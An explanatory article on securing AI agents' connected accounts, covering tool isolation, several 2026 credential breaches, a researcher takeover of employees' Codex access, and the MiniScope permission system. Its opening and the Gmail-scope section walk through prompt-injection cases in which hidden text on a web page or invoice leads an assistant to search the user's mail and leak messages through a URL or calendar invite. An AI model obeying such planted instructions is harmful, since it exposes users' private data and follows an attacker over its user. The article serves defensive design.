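
Programmers can isolate tools in two ways. *Process isolation* stops one tool from reading another's memory, files or credentials. *Context isolation*, which an agent can lack even if it has process isolation, keeps data that one tool returns out of the context the model uses for another.

Suppose our user's assistant has a mail tool and a web tool, each in its own sandbox. The mail tool holds the Gmail token. The web tool has no credential and can't open the mail tool's files. The user asks the assistant to compare the bank details on the printing firm's invoice with those on the firm's website. Somebody has hidden an instruction on that website.

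1. The mail tool returns the invoice, and its text enters the model's context.
2. The web tool fetches the firm's page. The hidden text tells the assistant to find the latest message from the user's bank and put its contents in the address of the next page it opens.
3. If the model follows the instruction, it calls the mail tool. The mail tool uses its own token, as it should, and returns the message from the bank.
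4. The model calls the web tool with an address that contains the message. The attacker's server receives the request and records the address.

The sandboxes worked as intended. The web tool never touched the token or the mail tool's files, and Gmail received an ordinary search. The private message leaked through the model's context, which links the two tools. This can happen even without an attacker, for instance if the assistant copies a detail from a private email into a web search because it seems relevant.

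Conversely, context isolation alone does not protect stored credentials. If the runtime kept the page's text away from the mail tool but ran both tools under one operating system account without sandboxes, a malicious web tool could open the file containing the Gmail token.

### Designs that separate tools

Researchers proposed separating tools before OpenClaw existed. In 2025, Wu, Roesner and colleagues presented IsolateGPT, an architecture for isolating execution within an agent. Pirch and colleagues cite it alongside designs that separate an agent's data from its decisions about what to do next, or that discard untrusted text while the agent plans.

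Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call its own context with only the data it needs, and passing results on through explicit channels. Applied to the invoice, this might work as follows:

1. A separate model call reads the firm's web page. It has no access to the mail tool, and the runtime accepts only a bank account number from it.
2. The runtime checks that the answer looks like an account number and labels it as coming from the website.
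3. The main model receives the number and compares it with the invoice. It never sees the hidden instruction.
4. A fixed rule outside the model prevents text from the user's mail from entering a web request unless she has allowed it.

The page can still supply a false account number, as a forged tab could in the ToolJack tests, but it can no longer start a search of her mail. The fourth step adds a second barrier in case a planted instruction arrives another way, perhaps by email.

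This works best when the answer has a narrow format. If the user wants a summary of the page, the first model call has to return free text, and the hidden instruction may remain in the summary. The fixed rule also interferes with reasonable requests, such as searching the web for a supplier that an email mentions. Each separate context needs another model call, which takes time and money.

IronClaw runs tools in restricted environments where they can access only the workspace and contact only listed addresses, but these limits don't cover tools it reaches through an MCP server. NemoClaw puts the whole agent in a container, filters its network traffic and keeps credentials where the agent can't read them directly. A skill inside the container can still register new tools or redirect a trusted tool to different code.

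The security gain is easiest to see in the sandbox attacks, where OpenClaw failed all five tests and each of the other three agents failed one at most. The effect on usefulness and speed is less clear, because Pirch and colleagues didn't measure how many ordinary tasks each agent could complete or how much the protections slowed it down. Part of IronClaw's better score comes from having fewer features, which they give as the reason four attacks didn't apply to it. Nanobot also has a sandbox, which is off by default because it works only on Linux. After the researchers switched it on, Nanobot blocked eight attacks, compared with IronClaw's five.

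## The Composio breach and the risk of storing tokens in one place

Composio stores account connections for other companies' agents. A startup that builds an email assistant, for example, can use Composio instead of writing its own Gmail connector and storing its users' tokens. Composio keeps each user's token and attaches it to the agent's tool calls, much as Corvic's vault does. In May 2026, an attacker ran code in the sandbox where Composio executes these calls and obtained thousands of GitHub tokens, many of them for the accounts of people who had probably never heard of Composio.

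### How the attacker got in

Composio (2026) published a bulletin on 21 May and kept adding to it until 27 May. The company gives this order of events:

1. The attacker tried many combinations of exploits, following patterns that Composio believes a language model had generated. One gave them a foothold in an internal agent that Composio used to monitor its infrastructure and report failing connectors.
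2. The attacker used this agent to get into the automated systems that repair connectors.
3. From there they registered malicious tool definitions in the sandbox.
4. After gaining further privileges step by step, they could run any code they liked in the sandbox.

Composio doesn't explain how the attacker got from the sandbox to the stored tokens.

A program that reports failing connectors mostly needs to read error messages, while one that repairs them has to be able to change them. Anyone who can change a connector may be able to influence what happens to the tokens passing through it. The attacker moved from the monitoring agent to the repair systems, which suggests that the agent had more access than its job required, or that the repair systems accepted its requests too readily. Composio hasn't published the permissions involved, so it is hard to tell which.

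Composio describes the attacker as highly skilled and "likely augmented by advanced AI systems", partly because the attacker moved so fast. That may well be right, but Composio has an obvious reason to overstate the attacker's skill, since it had just lost its customers' tokens.

### The employees' Gmail tokens

The attacker also obtained some Composio employees' Gmail tokens and used them to get into auxiliary systems through *magic links*, which are sign-in links that a service emails to users instead of asking for a password. Anyone who can read a user's mailbox can request a link, open it and sign in as that user.

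It isn't clear when this happened. Kapoor (2026), in *The Composio Breach*, makes it the start of the attack: one employee's Gmail token let the attacker sign in to the monitoring agent, and everything else followed. But Kapoor relies on Composio's public disclosure, and Composio doesn't put the events in that order. Its own sequence begins with the exploits. It describes the Gmail tokens in a separate notice, which refers to several employees and gives no place in the sequence. (Kapoor's employer, Material Security, sells software that monitors OAuth connections.)

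The attacker could equally have found the Gmail tokens after getting in and used them to spread further. Composio traces this part of the attack to its staging system, where it tests software before release. Employees may have connected their own mailboxes there to test the Gmail connector. That would fit the later date slightly better, but it is a guess.

A token for reading mail can also let a thief sign in to other services. If our user's Gmail token leaked, the thief could try every service that emails her sign-in links ("magic links"), including services she never connected to an assistant. Composio recommends turning magic links off for auxiliary systems.

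### What the attacker reached

The leaked connections that Composio lists by service add up to 5,042, of which 5,001 were for GitHub. Of the other 41, 12 were for Gmail and 19 belonged to Composio's own test accounts. Composio says the total was about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it held around 1.7 million.

One of the leaked GitHub tokens was an internal token that gave access to Composio's production code. Composio obfuscated the code, starting with the sign-in system, to make it less useful for finding further flaws, and took its dashboard offline during the work. It reports that the software it distributes to developers remained safe.

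The attacker also probably reached a cache containing 5,241 API keys. A customer's program presents its Composio API key when it requests a tool call, so a thief with the key could ask Composio to act on accounts connected to that customer's project without having the tokens for those accounts. Before the breach, the thief could also have fetched the tokens through one of Composio's API functions if the customer had switched off a setting called "mask secrets". Composio now withholds the tokens regardless of the setting.

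Kapoor writes that the attackers exfiltrated the 5,241 Composio keys, and counts them together with the GitHub tokens as "10,242 doors". Composio says only that the attacker "likely had access to" the cache. The total is also misleading because a GitHub token gives access to one person's account, while a Composio key might have given access to thousands of accounts, or to none if nobody copied it.

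The 0.3% is therefore best read as the minimum that Composio could confirm. Hyperagent, an agent platform and Composio customer, reports in *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that it found further unusual activity in its Composio account on 23 May, and that Composio could not rule out that the attacker had reached tokens for other services. Hyperagent dates the possible exposure from 06:00 UTC on 21 May, about two hours before the period for which Composio told customers to check their GitHub activity.

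While its investigation continued, Composio declined to say whether the attacker had read users' emails, messages or project data. In June, Composio's list of incident posts contained the bulletin and reports on two earlier incidents, but no final report on the breach.

### Revoking the tokens

When a customer deletes a connection, Composio stops using the token, but Google has its own record of the grant and may continue to accept the token until it expires or someone revokes it. An attacker who has a copy may therefore still be able to use it after Composio deletes its own. A service should revoke a token before deleting it, because a revocation request normally has to include the token.

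How much Composio could do on its customers' behalf depended on the credential:

| Credential | What Composio did | What was left to others |
|---|---|---|
| Composio API key | Deleted every key created before 11 pm Pacific time on 22 May | Customers created new keys and put them into their products |
| OAuth token that the provider lets Composio revoke | Revoked tokens across roughly 100 services | Users reconnected their accounts |
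| OAuth token that the provider won't revoke on request | Referred customers to the provider | Users or administrators removed the app at the provider |
| API key for an outside service | Revoked keys at a few services, such as Cloudflare, and alerted more than 50 providers | Users revoked the key at the provider and created another |

Composio says it can't revoke some connections, which it puts at under 5%. If that is a share of all active connections, the number could be as high as about 80,000. Google, for example, refuses a revocation request if a Workspace administrator approved the app, or if somebody has deleted or disabled the app's registration with Google. In both cases the token still passes Google's validity check. A startup that reacted to the breach by deleting its Google registration could therefore have made its users' tokens harder to revoke.

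API keys are harder to cancel, because most services give Composio no way to do it. Hyperagent told users who had entered a Telegram key to cancel it at Telegram themselves. Hyperagent switched off every integration that went through Composio and checked that the OAuth revocations had worked. It still advised people to sign in to each provider, confirm that Composio no longer had access, and review recent activity. Pressing "disconnect" in Hyperagent removed the credential from Hyperagent but didn't remove the permission at Google. A user who had connected Gmail would have to look for Composio's name in her Google account settings.

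Mintlify (2026), another Composio customer, had fewer credentials to replace because its GitHub and GitLab connections had never gone through Composio. As a precaution, it replaced the credentials of affected users of its Slack agent and workflows.

Composio's quick response also caused damage. It revoked the 5,241 cached keys at once and acknowledged that this might have taken customers' products offline. It deleted all the other old keys at 11 pm on 23 May, 18 hours after its first advisory about leaked keys, so any product still using one stopped working. Composio also limited existing keys to the internet addresses each customer had used recently. This makes a stolen key much less useful, but a customer on a new network could find that a valid key no longer worked.

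### Composio's design since September

O'Leary (2026), in *Two questions every security review asks us*, describes how Composio now handles credentials. He writes for the company and doesn't mention the May breach, so it isn't always clear which parts are new. His main claims are:

- Composio encrypts each project's tokens under a key for that project, and encrypts that key with another one held in Amazon's key management service. A thief who copied the database alone couldn't read the tokens.
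- Each tool call runs in its own container, which exists only for that call and retains no credential afterward.
- Composio's API never returns a token. A developer who needs an unusual function of an outside service can have Composio make the request.
- Composio stores only hashes of its API keys. A *hash* is the result of a one-way calculation, which lets Composio check a key that a customer presents but not reconstruct it.

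The last two changes address weaknesses from May. A thief couldn't use a cache of hashes to call Composio, and could no longer use a stolen API key to fetch tokens. The thief could still use the key to make tool calls until someone revoked it.

Encryption by project would probably have helped less, because the attacker was running code in the sandbox, and Composio has to decrypt a token to use it. Running each execution in its own container is more relevant, because an attacker who takes over a single call should find at most one user's credential there and no other customer's call to interfere with. But if someone registered malicious tool definitions again, as the attacker did in May, the malicious tool would run in a fresh container for each person who called it and might collect their tokens one at a time. This depends on whether code in the container can read the token. Corvic adds the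 token outside the process that runs the code, while O'Leary's description doesn't make clear whether the code can read it.

O'Leary also says little about the monitoring agent and the repair systems. He says that Composio's internal services no longer share fixed secrets and that its staff have no standing access to customer data, but customers can't tell from this what an automated repair system can change.

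For customers who want more control, Composio offers a proxy that runs in the customer's own cloud and holds the only means of decrypting the tokens. O'Leary writes that if the customer revokes the master key, "every credential goes dead immediately". This is true of the encrypted copies, but a Gmail token that a thief has already decrypted still works, and only Google can cancel it.

Two of Composio's defaults are surprising after the May breach. When a customer deletes a connected account, Composio doesn't ask the provider to revoke the token unless the customer adds `revoke_on_delete=true` to the request. Composio also logs the full contents of requests and responses and keeps them for up to a year unless the customer turns this off. Private messages from a mail search can therefore stay in Composio's logs long after the task is finished.

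Outsiders have checked some of this. O'Leary cites a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor examines whether a company followed its stated controls over a period. He also cites a penetration test by AppSecure Security, after which Composio fixed every critical and high-severity finding. Composio offers the audit report and a summary of the test through its trust center. O'Leary says the test covered the web application, the developer APIs and the two software kits, but the May attacker came in through an internal agent. A third firm, Latacora, helps run Composio's security program, so it is hardly an independent check.

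### Vercel and Context.ai

A month before the Composio breach, an attacker used a stolen OAuth token to get into Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications. The token came from Context.ai, a small company that makes an AI tool.

According to Trend Micro, the intrusion began in about February 2026, when a computer at Context.ai was infected with Lumma Stealer, a malicious program that collects passwords and tokens. In March, Context.ai detected and blocked an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, but it later learned that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Context.ai believes the intruder used one of these tokens to reach Vercel's Google Workspace, although Vercel wasn't a customer.

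A Vercel employee had signed up for the tool with his work account. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice exposed 150M+ downloads, and 200K servers to complete takeover* adds that he had given it full read access to his Google Drive. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over his Google Workspace account, then his Vercel account, and from there reached customers' environment variables. Read access to Drive wouldn't normally let someone take over a Google account, and Vercel doesn't explain how the attacker did it.

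Vercel lets customers mark an environment variable as "sensitive", which stops anyone from reading its value afterwards. The attacker decrypted variables without this mark, which Vercel calls "non-sensitive". Customers had apparently stored API keys, database passwords and signing keys in some of them, since Vercel advised replacing these. Vercel also warned that deleting a project or a whole Vercel account wouldn't make a stolen secret safe. It closed the incident on 16 October, about six months after disclosing it.

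This breach passed through two central stores, Context.ai's tokens and Vercel's environment variables. One employee connected them by trying an AI tool, and Vercel's customers had no say in that decision.

### OpenCode Console

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, disclosed a security incident the day after Vercel closed its own. OpenCode's paid Console service lets a team share access to AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Console stores the team's OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keys and adds them to requests, so members never see them. An attacker got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. OpenCode warned 1.4% of Console users that the attacker might have obtained their keys.

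In this case the harm was visible almost at once, because using a stolen key for an AI model adds charges to the owner's account. Some developers noticed the charges before they heard from OpenCode. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) reports that one user had lost $281 at OpenAI and $168 at Anthropic, and that another put his losses at $1,700. Anthropic revoked keys that it considered compromised, Google suspended projects with signs of misuse, and OpenAI refunded credits. Copying a private GitHub repository adds no such charges, which may partly explain why so little is known about what happened to the Composio tokens.

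OpenCode linked the breach to "distillation", which means training a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. Some security specialists doubt this, and nobody has shown what the attacker used the answers for. OpenCode hasn't disclosed how the attacker got in.

Removing a key from Console doesn't disable it at OpenAI, as Clubic's *OpenCode piraté, des clés API exposées* points out. The security company Safeguard, whose advice Infosecurity Magazine summarizes, recommends creating a replacement key before revoking the old one, then testing the old one to confirm it fails. It also recommends replacing keys that show no suspicious activity.

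People who used only OpenCode's local application were unaffected, because their keys had never left their own computers.

### One store or many machines

Local storage is less safe than the OpenCode case suggests. In August 2026, Okta examined a free sample of stolen data from 5,871 infected computers. The sample contained 9,213 unexpired Google sign-in tokens, and about 70% of the machines had at least one Google token, expired or not. It also contained 24 API keys for AI services that still worked. Criminals collect such data automatically and sell it in bulk, so they can steal tokens from an ordinary person's laptop without targeting that person.

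Okta's sample contains only infected computers, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a given laptop is to lose a token. Most of the items in it are also browser sessions, not tokens that an agent platform would hold. The sample does show that attackers can collect scattered secrets with little effort. Another example came in November, when an attacker with stolen GitHub credentials added malicious code to tens of thousands of repositories. The code ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent secrets to the attacker, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

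Storing tokens in one place doesn't by itself reduce the expected loss. Suppose 1,000 companies each hold 1,000 tokens, and each has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes all its tokens. On average, attackers get 10,000 tokens a year. If one service holds all million tokens and has the same 1% chance of losing them, the average is the same, but the tokens are lost all at once in a rare breach instead of in about ten smaller breaches a year. Central storage is better on average only if the service is harder to break into than its customers, or if a breach exposes only some of its tokens.

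A company whose main business is storing tokens can afford specialists that a five-person startup can't. It can also divide its store, and the confirmed losses at Composio were a small fraction of the total. But a million tokens will attract more capable attackers than a thousand. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) describes how a breach at Klue, a business intelligence service connected to its customers' Salesforce accounts, affected at least five security companies in June, even though they presumably took some care with their own systems.

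The strongest practical argument for a central service is that it makes recovering from a breach easier. Composio could revoke tokens across about 100 services within days, and it had logs and a list of attacker addresses to give its customers. If an attacker had taken the same 5,001 GitHub tokens from 5,001 laptops, most of the owners might never have found out. But a breach of a central service also forces all its users to act at once, including those whose tokens the attacker never touched.

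A password manager avoids much of this problem. In November 2026, an attacker used an employee's GitHub account to reach 1Password's backend and took customers' names, email addresses and some account-recovery tokens. The company says the attacker didn't get into customers' vaults. Network Security Magazine's *1Password Discloses Breach* (2026) explains that 1Password never stores the account passwords and Secret Keys that users need to open their vaults.

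An agent vault can't simply copy this design, because some running program must be able to use the token while the user is away. Composio's customer-managed keys move that program to the startup's own cloud, so a thief who broke into Composio's storage would find only encrypted tokens. The startup then has to defend the proxy, which is part of the work it hired Composio to do. That extra work is probably worthwhile for a company with many users and a security team. For the five-person startup, keeping tokens with a specialist seems the better choice, provided the startup connects only the accounts its product needs and knows in advance how to revoke their tokens.

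## Access through a stolen assistant account

An attacker who signs in to a user's assistant account can use the accounts connected to it without breaking into the token store. On 25 July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. One of those employees had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the company's GitHub organization. The researchers told Codex to propose a change to OpenAI's internal code, and it did. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026), published in September, describes how they gained access.

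### From the help forum to the employee's account

OpenAI's help forum runs on software from another company, Discourse, and people can sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts. The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers uploaded a malicious image to the forum. A flaw in an outdated image-processing library, libheif, let them run their own code on the forum's server.
2. From the server, they reached the tokens that OpenAI issues when somebody signs in to the forum.
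3. These tokens also gave access to the same people's ChatGPT and Codex accounts. The owners didn't have to click anything.
4. The researchers found an employee whose Codex was connected to GitHub, and had Codex propose a change in a pull request.

Claude helped a good deal with the first step. Opus 4.8 found that the forum's copy of libheif lacked several security fixes but struggled to write a reliable attack. Opus 5, released during the research, broke into the researchers' own Discourse test site after four hours.

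The third step was a failure of least privilege. A forum has to identify the person signing in, but it doesn't need access to their ChatGPT account. C5N's *Hackearon cuentas de OpenAI con ayuda de Claude* reports that the forum's tokens carried more permissions than they needed. The Hacker News notes that OpenAI hasn't publicly described the login flaw, but the company's response fits this explanation. In a statement quoted in Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI'daki güvenlik açığı, Claude ile keşfedildi*, OpenAI says it restricted what the forum's sign-in tokens can do and revoked the affected tokens and sessions.

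According to Hacktron, an attacker could have taken over the account of anyone who logged in to the forum, not just employees.

### Why the researchers needed no GitHub credential

A user connects Codex to her GitHub account once, by authorizing the Codex application, as BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise* explains. After that, whenever she gives Codex a task, it starts a container in the cloud and works on the repository she has selected.

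The next morning she opens ChatGPT, and her browser sends OpenAI a credential that identifies her session. OpenAI finds her account and its GitHub connection. GitHub then receives a request from an application she has authorized, but it cannot check who typed the instruction. If an intruder has taken over her session, OpenAI finds the same connection and GitHub receives the same kind of request.

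A vault doesn't stop an intruder in the assistant account, because the intruder never needs to see the token. Short token lifetimes don't help much either. The tokens GitHub issues to an installed application expire after an hour (Plumb, 2026, *Monorepos make coding agents more useful*), which hinders a thief who has copied one. But an intruder in the assistant account can give Codex another task, and the platform gets a new token.

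BeyondTrust's researchers stole an actual GitHub token through a flaw in Codex. OpenAI fixed that flaw in January 2026 and limited GitHub token access on 30 January, six months before Hacktron's test. The limit would also have restricted what Hacktron could do if it narrowed what the tokens permit, but not if it only made them harder to reach.

Approval prompts also do little to stop an intruder who controls the account, because the prompts appear on the intruder's screen. The intruder can approve each action or change the app's setting from "Always ask" to a more permissive option.

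### What the pull request proved

The pull request proved that the researchers could control an employee's Codex and use it to write to OpenAI's main internal repository, `openai/openai`. The connection presumably also let them read the repository, since write access to a private repository normally includes read access.

The pull request showed that the researchers could propose a change to a file in the repository, not that they could modify the file itself, as C5N says. GitHub lets a repository's owners require reviews and automated checks before anyone merges a change, and Hacktron didn't try to merge anything, so we can't tell from this case whether an intruder could have put malicious code into an OpenAI product. But a pull request can do damage before anyone accepts it, because many projects automatically run tests on the proposed code, and those tests may have access to secrets.

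Hacktron says it didn't read the source code. In a later review, OpenAI found "limited reads" of private-repository metadata, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI hack*. C5N reports that commits were read too. A *commit* is a recorded change, so reading one can reveal some code. Hacktron's and OpenAI's accounts may well be compatible, because Codex has to inspect a repository before it can prepare a change, even if the researchers never look at what it retrieves.

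The possible exposure was much larger than what the researchers demonstrated. `openai/openai` is a *monorepo*, a single repository that holds the code for many projects. Plumb explains that GitHub grants read access to a repository as a whole, so an application that can read one directory of a monorepo can read them all. The rules on reviews and merging don't limit what the application can read. Once the researchers were in the employee's account, the code stayed private mostly because of their own restraint.

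Hacktron also says it could "theoretically access" Slack and email, since people can connect both to ChatGPT. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't demonstrate it, and access would depend on what each employee had connected.

The work was only partly authorized, although The Indian Express calls it an authorized security test. OpenAI paid a $6,500 bounty for the flaw on its own side, but said its bounty program explicitly excluded testing of the forum. Hacktron sent OpenAI its first report several hours before opening the pull request.

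### Stolen session cookies

Most thieves can use a stolen *session cookie* instead of a flaw in a forum. A session cookie is a string that a website usually stores in a user's browser when she signs in. The browser sends it with later requests so that she doesn't have to sign in each time. Like a bearer token, it normally works for anyone who has a copy. The thief doesn't need her password or the code from her phone, because she has already supplied both.

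This applies to Claude as much as to ChatGPT. In the ToolJack tests, McHugh's program copied the credential for a Claude session. Browser sessions made up most of the stolen data that Okta examined.

Suppose a thief copies a user's Claude session, and the user has connected Gmail and Google Drive. The thief can ask Claude to search the user's mail for contracts and summarize her Drive files. If the thief had stolen her Google password instead, Google might have asked for a second factor or warned her about a new device. Neither happens here because the thief never signs in to Google.

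The forum flaw and a stolen cookie give an intruder much the same access. However, the forum flaw exposed many accounts at once, while cookie thieves usually have to infect one computer at a time. OpenAI could close the forum flaw by changing its own systems. Anthropic or OpenAI can cancel a stolen session once they know about it, but they may have no flaw of their own to fix.

Thieves can also take the credentials that coding tools store outside the browser. In May 2026, Hackread reported that a package offering an interface for Codex, with 27,000 downloads a week, was stealing its users' OpenAI refresh tokens. The published package worked as advertised, but for about a month it also sent the user's Codex credentials to the attacker every time it ran. According to The Hacker News, the public source code on GitHub was clean, so a developer who reviewed it there would have found nothing wrong.

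### What administrators can see and revoke

It would be too strong to say that an employer can neither see nor revoke an assistant's access to Gmail and Drive. A Google Workspace administrator can list the outside applications that employees have connected to their work accounts, withdraw an application's access, and block it for everyone. The administrator can't necessarily see or end the assistant session that a thief is using. How much control the employer has depends on who manages each account:

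| Connection | Google Workspace administrator | Administrator of the assistant workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Work Google account, company assistant account | Can see and withdraw the grant | Can disable the app |
| Work Google account, personal assistant account | Can see and withdraw the grant | No control |
| Personal Google account, company assistant account | No control | Can disable the app |
| Personal Google account, personal assistant account | No control | No control |

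The second row is the difficult case for employers. An employee connects her personal Claude account to her work email, and a thief steals the Claude session from her home computer. Her employer can cut off Claude's access to the mailbox, but it can't sign the thief out or read the conversations in which Claude has already quoted her messages. The Vercel breach also began with a work account connected to an outside tool that the company didn't manage.

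Google's records can show that Claude has access to Drive and is using it, but Google can't easily distinguish the thief's searches from the employee's, because both come from Anthropic's servers under the same grant. The assistant platform is better placed to notice the misuse, since it can detect when instructions start coming from an unfamiliar computer or network.

When someone discovers a stolen session, the platform or the user should end it as soon as possible. Withdrawing only the Gmail grant leaves the thief with access to GitHub and all the saved conversations. Ending the session may not be enough, because the thief could have set up a scheduled task that keeps reading new mail. The user should therefore check her tasks and settings for anything she didn't create.

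Erik Avakian, a former chief information security officer for the state of Pennsylvania, tells Plumb that companies should start with the credential rather than the agent. For each coding agent, they should find out whose identity it uses, which repositories it can read or change, and what other systems it can reach. These checks are much easier to do before a theft than during one.

### Keeping intruders out

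OpenAI made the most direct fix for the Hacktron attack by limiting what a forum's sign-in token can do. An attacker who broke into the forum could then impersonate people there but not in ChatGPT. Discourse also moved its image processing into a sandbox, so another flaw like the one in libheif should do less damage.

Companies can also look for such flaws before an attacker does. OpenAI has since hired Hacktron to help, and Zhang writes in *Partnering with OpenAI* that they will prioritize testing connections with third-party services.

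Shorter sessions make a stolen credential useless sooner. They help most when some time passes before the credential is used, as when a criminal collects cookies from thousands of computers and sells them in bulk. They would have helped less against Hacktron, whose researchers took over the employee's account and opened the pull request within about two hours. A session that lasted a working day would have given them enough time. Shorter-lived forum tokens might still have reduced the number of accounts they could choose from, if the server held tokens from earlier sign-ins.

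Device binding stops a thief from using a copied cookie on another computer, but it might not have stopped Hacktron's researchers. If a forum token was enough to start a new ChatGPT session, OpenAI's servers might have bound that session to the researchers' computer.

### Limiting what an intruder can do

A platform can require a *fresh sign-in* before an assistant uses a sensitive connector. For example, a user might have to confirm her identity with a passkey (a cryptographic key on her phone or computer) before Codex opens a private repository. Unlike an approval prompt, this requires something that a stolen session doesn't contain. An intruder could still read her old conversations but couldn't start a new search of her mail.

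The platform must require the passkey itself and not accept another token from the same sign-in system, or a flaw like the forum's could defeat this check too. It must also protect the settings page, where an intruder might otherwise turn off the requirement or register a new passkey. Even then, a malicious program on the user's own computer can wait until she has signed in and then use the open session.

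Fresh sign-in is also inconvenient. Users would tire of providing a passkey for every email search, and nobody is there to provide one for a task that runs at three in the morning. A reasonable compromise is to require it when an unfamiliar device first uses a connector, and when somebody creates or changes a scheduled task. Our user would then rarely see the request on her usual laptop, while a thief with a copied cookie would see it almost immediately. This seems the most useful of the measures that limit an intruder, because it can block access to every connected account at once.

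Administrators can reduce what a stolen account can still reach by removing unused connections and limiting the others. Avakian recommends giving coding agents their own identities with short-lived credentials and narrow permissions, so that they don't inherit an employee's full access. An agent that only reviews code doesn't need write access. With read-only access, Hacktron couldn't have opened its pull request, although it could still have read the whole monorepo. To limit that, Avakian suggests splitting code into separate repositories if different people should have access to different parts.

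Alerts don't stop anything by themselves, and choosing what should trigger them is hard. A coding agent may read thousands of files on an ordinary day, so a large number of reads is weak evidence of a stolen account. A new device that uses the GitHub connector minutes after its first sign-in is more suspicious.

The response also has to be fast. OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report, and roughly seven hours after the researchers stopped testing. That is quick for a repair to a sign-in system, but a thief with access to Codex could copy a great deal of code in that time. A platform could suspend the connectors automatically when an alert goes off and restore them after a fresh sign-in, so a false alarm would delay the user by a few seconds.

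## Limiting what a connected account can be used for

Suspending a connector stops an intruder only after the intrusion has been detected. Narrow permissions limit the damage before then, whether the cause is a stolen token, a hijacked assistant account or hidden text in an invoice. A vault doesn't narrow permissions, which is why the over-privileged connector kept the highest score in Corvic's table.

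Someone first has to work out which permissions a task needs. Few users could do this themselves, since Gmail alone has 79 API methods (operations that other programs can call) and 10 permission scopes. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that calculates the permissions a task needs and enforces those limits.

### How MiniScope chooses permissions

Services publish a list of the scopes that allow each method. MiniScope reverses this list to get the set of methods each scope allows. If scope B allows everything scope A allows and more, MiniScope places A below B. If several scopes could go directly above A, it picks the one that allows the fewest methods. Google Calendar's 17 scopes form a single tree this way, while most of Slack's 84 stay separate.

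In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be reached through more than one branch of the tree. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can therefore grant more access than necessary. Suppose a task needs calls *a* and *b*. One scope allows *a* and three other methods, another allows *b* and three others, and a third allows *a*, *b* and three others. Choosing separately grants the first two scopes, which allow eight methods in total. The third scope alone covers both calls and allows only five methods.

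MiniScope finds the best combination by solving an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. Each scope $v$ has a variable $x_v$, which is 1 if MiniScope selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_{v} \text{cost}(v)\, x_v$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_{v\,:\,\text{subtree}(v)\, \cap\, S_i \neq \varnothing} x_v \geq 1 \quad \text{for every planned call } i$$

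Here $S_i$ is the set of scopes that accept call $i$, and $\text{subtree}(v)$ is scope $v$ and everything below it. The constraint requires at least one selected scope to cover each call. Each scope's weight is the number of methods it allows. If the user has already granted a scope, MiniScope fixes its variable at 1 and finds the addition with the lowest total weight.

MiniScope measures how broad a scope is by the methods it allows and ignores the data it reaches. It therefore treats Google's `calendar.events` as narrower than `calendar.events.owned`, which allows more methods but reaches only the calendars that the user owns. `calendar.events` also reaches calendars that other people share with the user, so for someone whose colleagues share their calendars, `calendar.events.owned` is probably the narrower scope.

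### How MiniScope enforces them

MiniScope runs between the agent and the connected services:

1. The agent turns the user's request into a plan of tool calls and submits the plan.
2. MiniScope calculates the scopes that the plan needs and compares them with what the user has already granted.
3. If something is missing, MiniScope asks her. She can allow it once, for this session or always, or refuse.
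4. The agent receives a session token, which identifies the session to MiniScope.
5. MiniScope checks every call against the granted scopes. If they cover it, MiniScope attaches the user's real credential and forwards the call.

Google doesn't have to change anything, because MiniScope does the checking. But the real credential has to be broad enough for whatever the user might approve later, so a thief who copied it from MiniScope's storage could ignore the limits.

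### One invoice in a mailbox of 40,000 messages

Suppose a user with 40,000 messages in Gmail asks an agent to find a printing firm's invoice and add the due date to her calendar. Google's `gmail.readonly` and `calendar.events` scopes are enough for this task, but ChatGPT requests the broader `gmail.modify` scope.

| Permission | Can send mail | Messages it can read | Messages the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
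| `gmail.modify` | Yes | 40,000 | 1 |
| `gmail.readonly` | No | 40,000 | 1 |
| The invoice only (Gmail has no such scope) | No | 1 | 1 |

If the invoice contains hidden instructions to forward the last ten messages from her bank, the read-only scope prevents the assistant from forwarding them. The assistant can still find and read them, because Gmail requires the same scope to read one message as to read all 40,000. It could then use the `calendar.events` scope to paste them into an event's description and invite the attacker as a guest.

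Google has a narrower scope, `gmail.metadata`, which lets an app read senders and subject lines but not message text, so the assistant couldn't use it to find the due date.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop an attack that stays within a granted scope. They suggest that a later version could also examine the arguments of each planned call, so that permission to send Slack messages might cover only one recipient. They left this out by default because users would have to answer many more questions.

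### What the tests measured

The researchers tested MiniScope on Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive, Google Storage, Slack, Dropbox, Outlook, Outlook Calendar, Notion and Zoom. A language model wrote the requests, which ranged from single calls to tasks across several applications. The researchers compared MiniScope with an agent that had no limits, one that needed separate permission for each method, and one that had a language model choose the scopes.

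The commercial models (GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) found the smallest set of scopes for 70% to 83% of requests, while two open models did so for only 20% to 34%. On average, GPT 5 chose scopes that allowed 3% to 12% more methods than MiniScope's. Qwen3, an open model, chose scopes that allowed more than twice as many methods as MiniScope's in tasks across several applications. The comparison used MiniScope's answers as the standard, so no model could do better. The results are still a good reason not to let a model choose the scopes, especially since a short calculation can find the smallest set exactly.

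Zhu and colleagues report that the calculation adds only 1% to 6% to the running time, or slightly more in their slowest case. A task across several applications took 4.91 seconds without limits, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 20.5 seconds when a language model chose the scopes. These figures exclude the time a user takes to answer a question.

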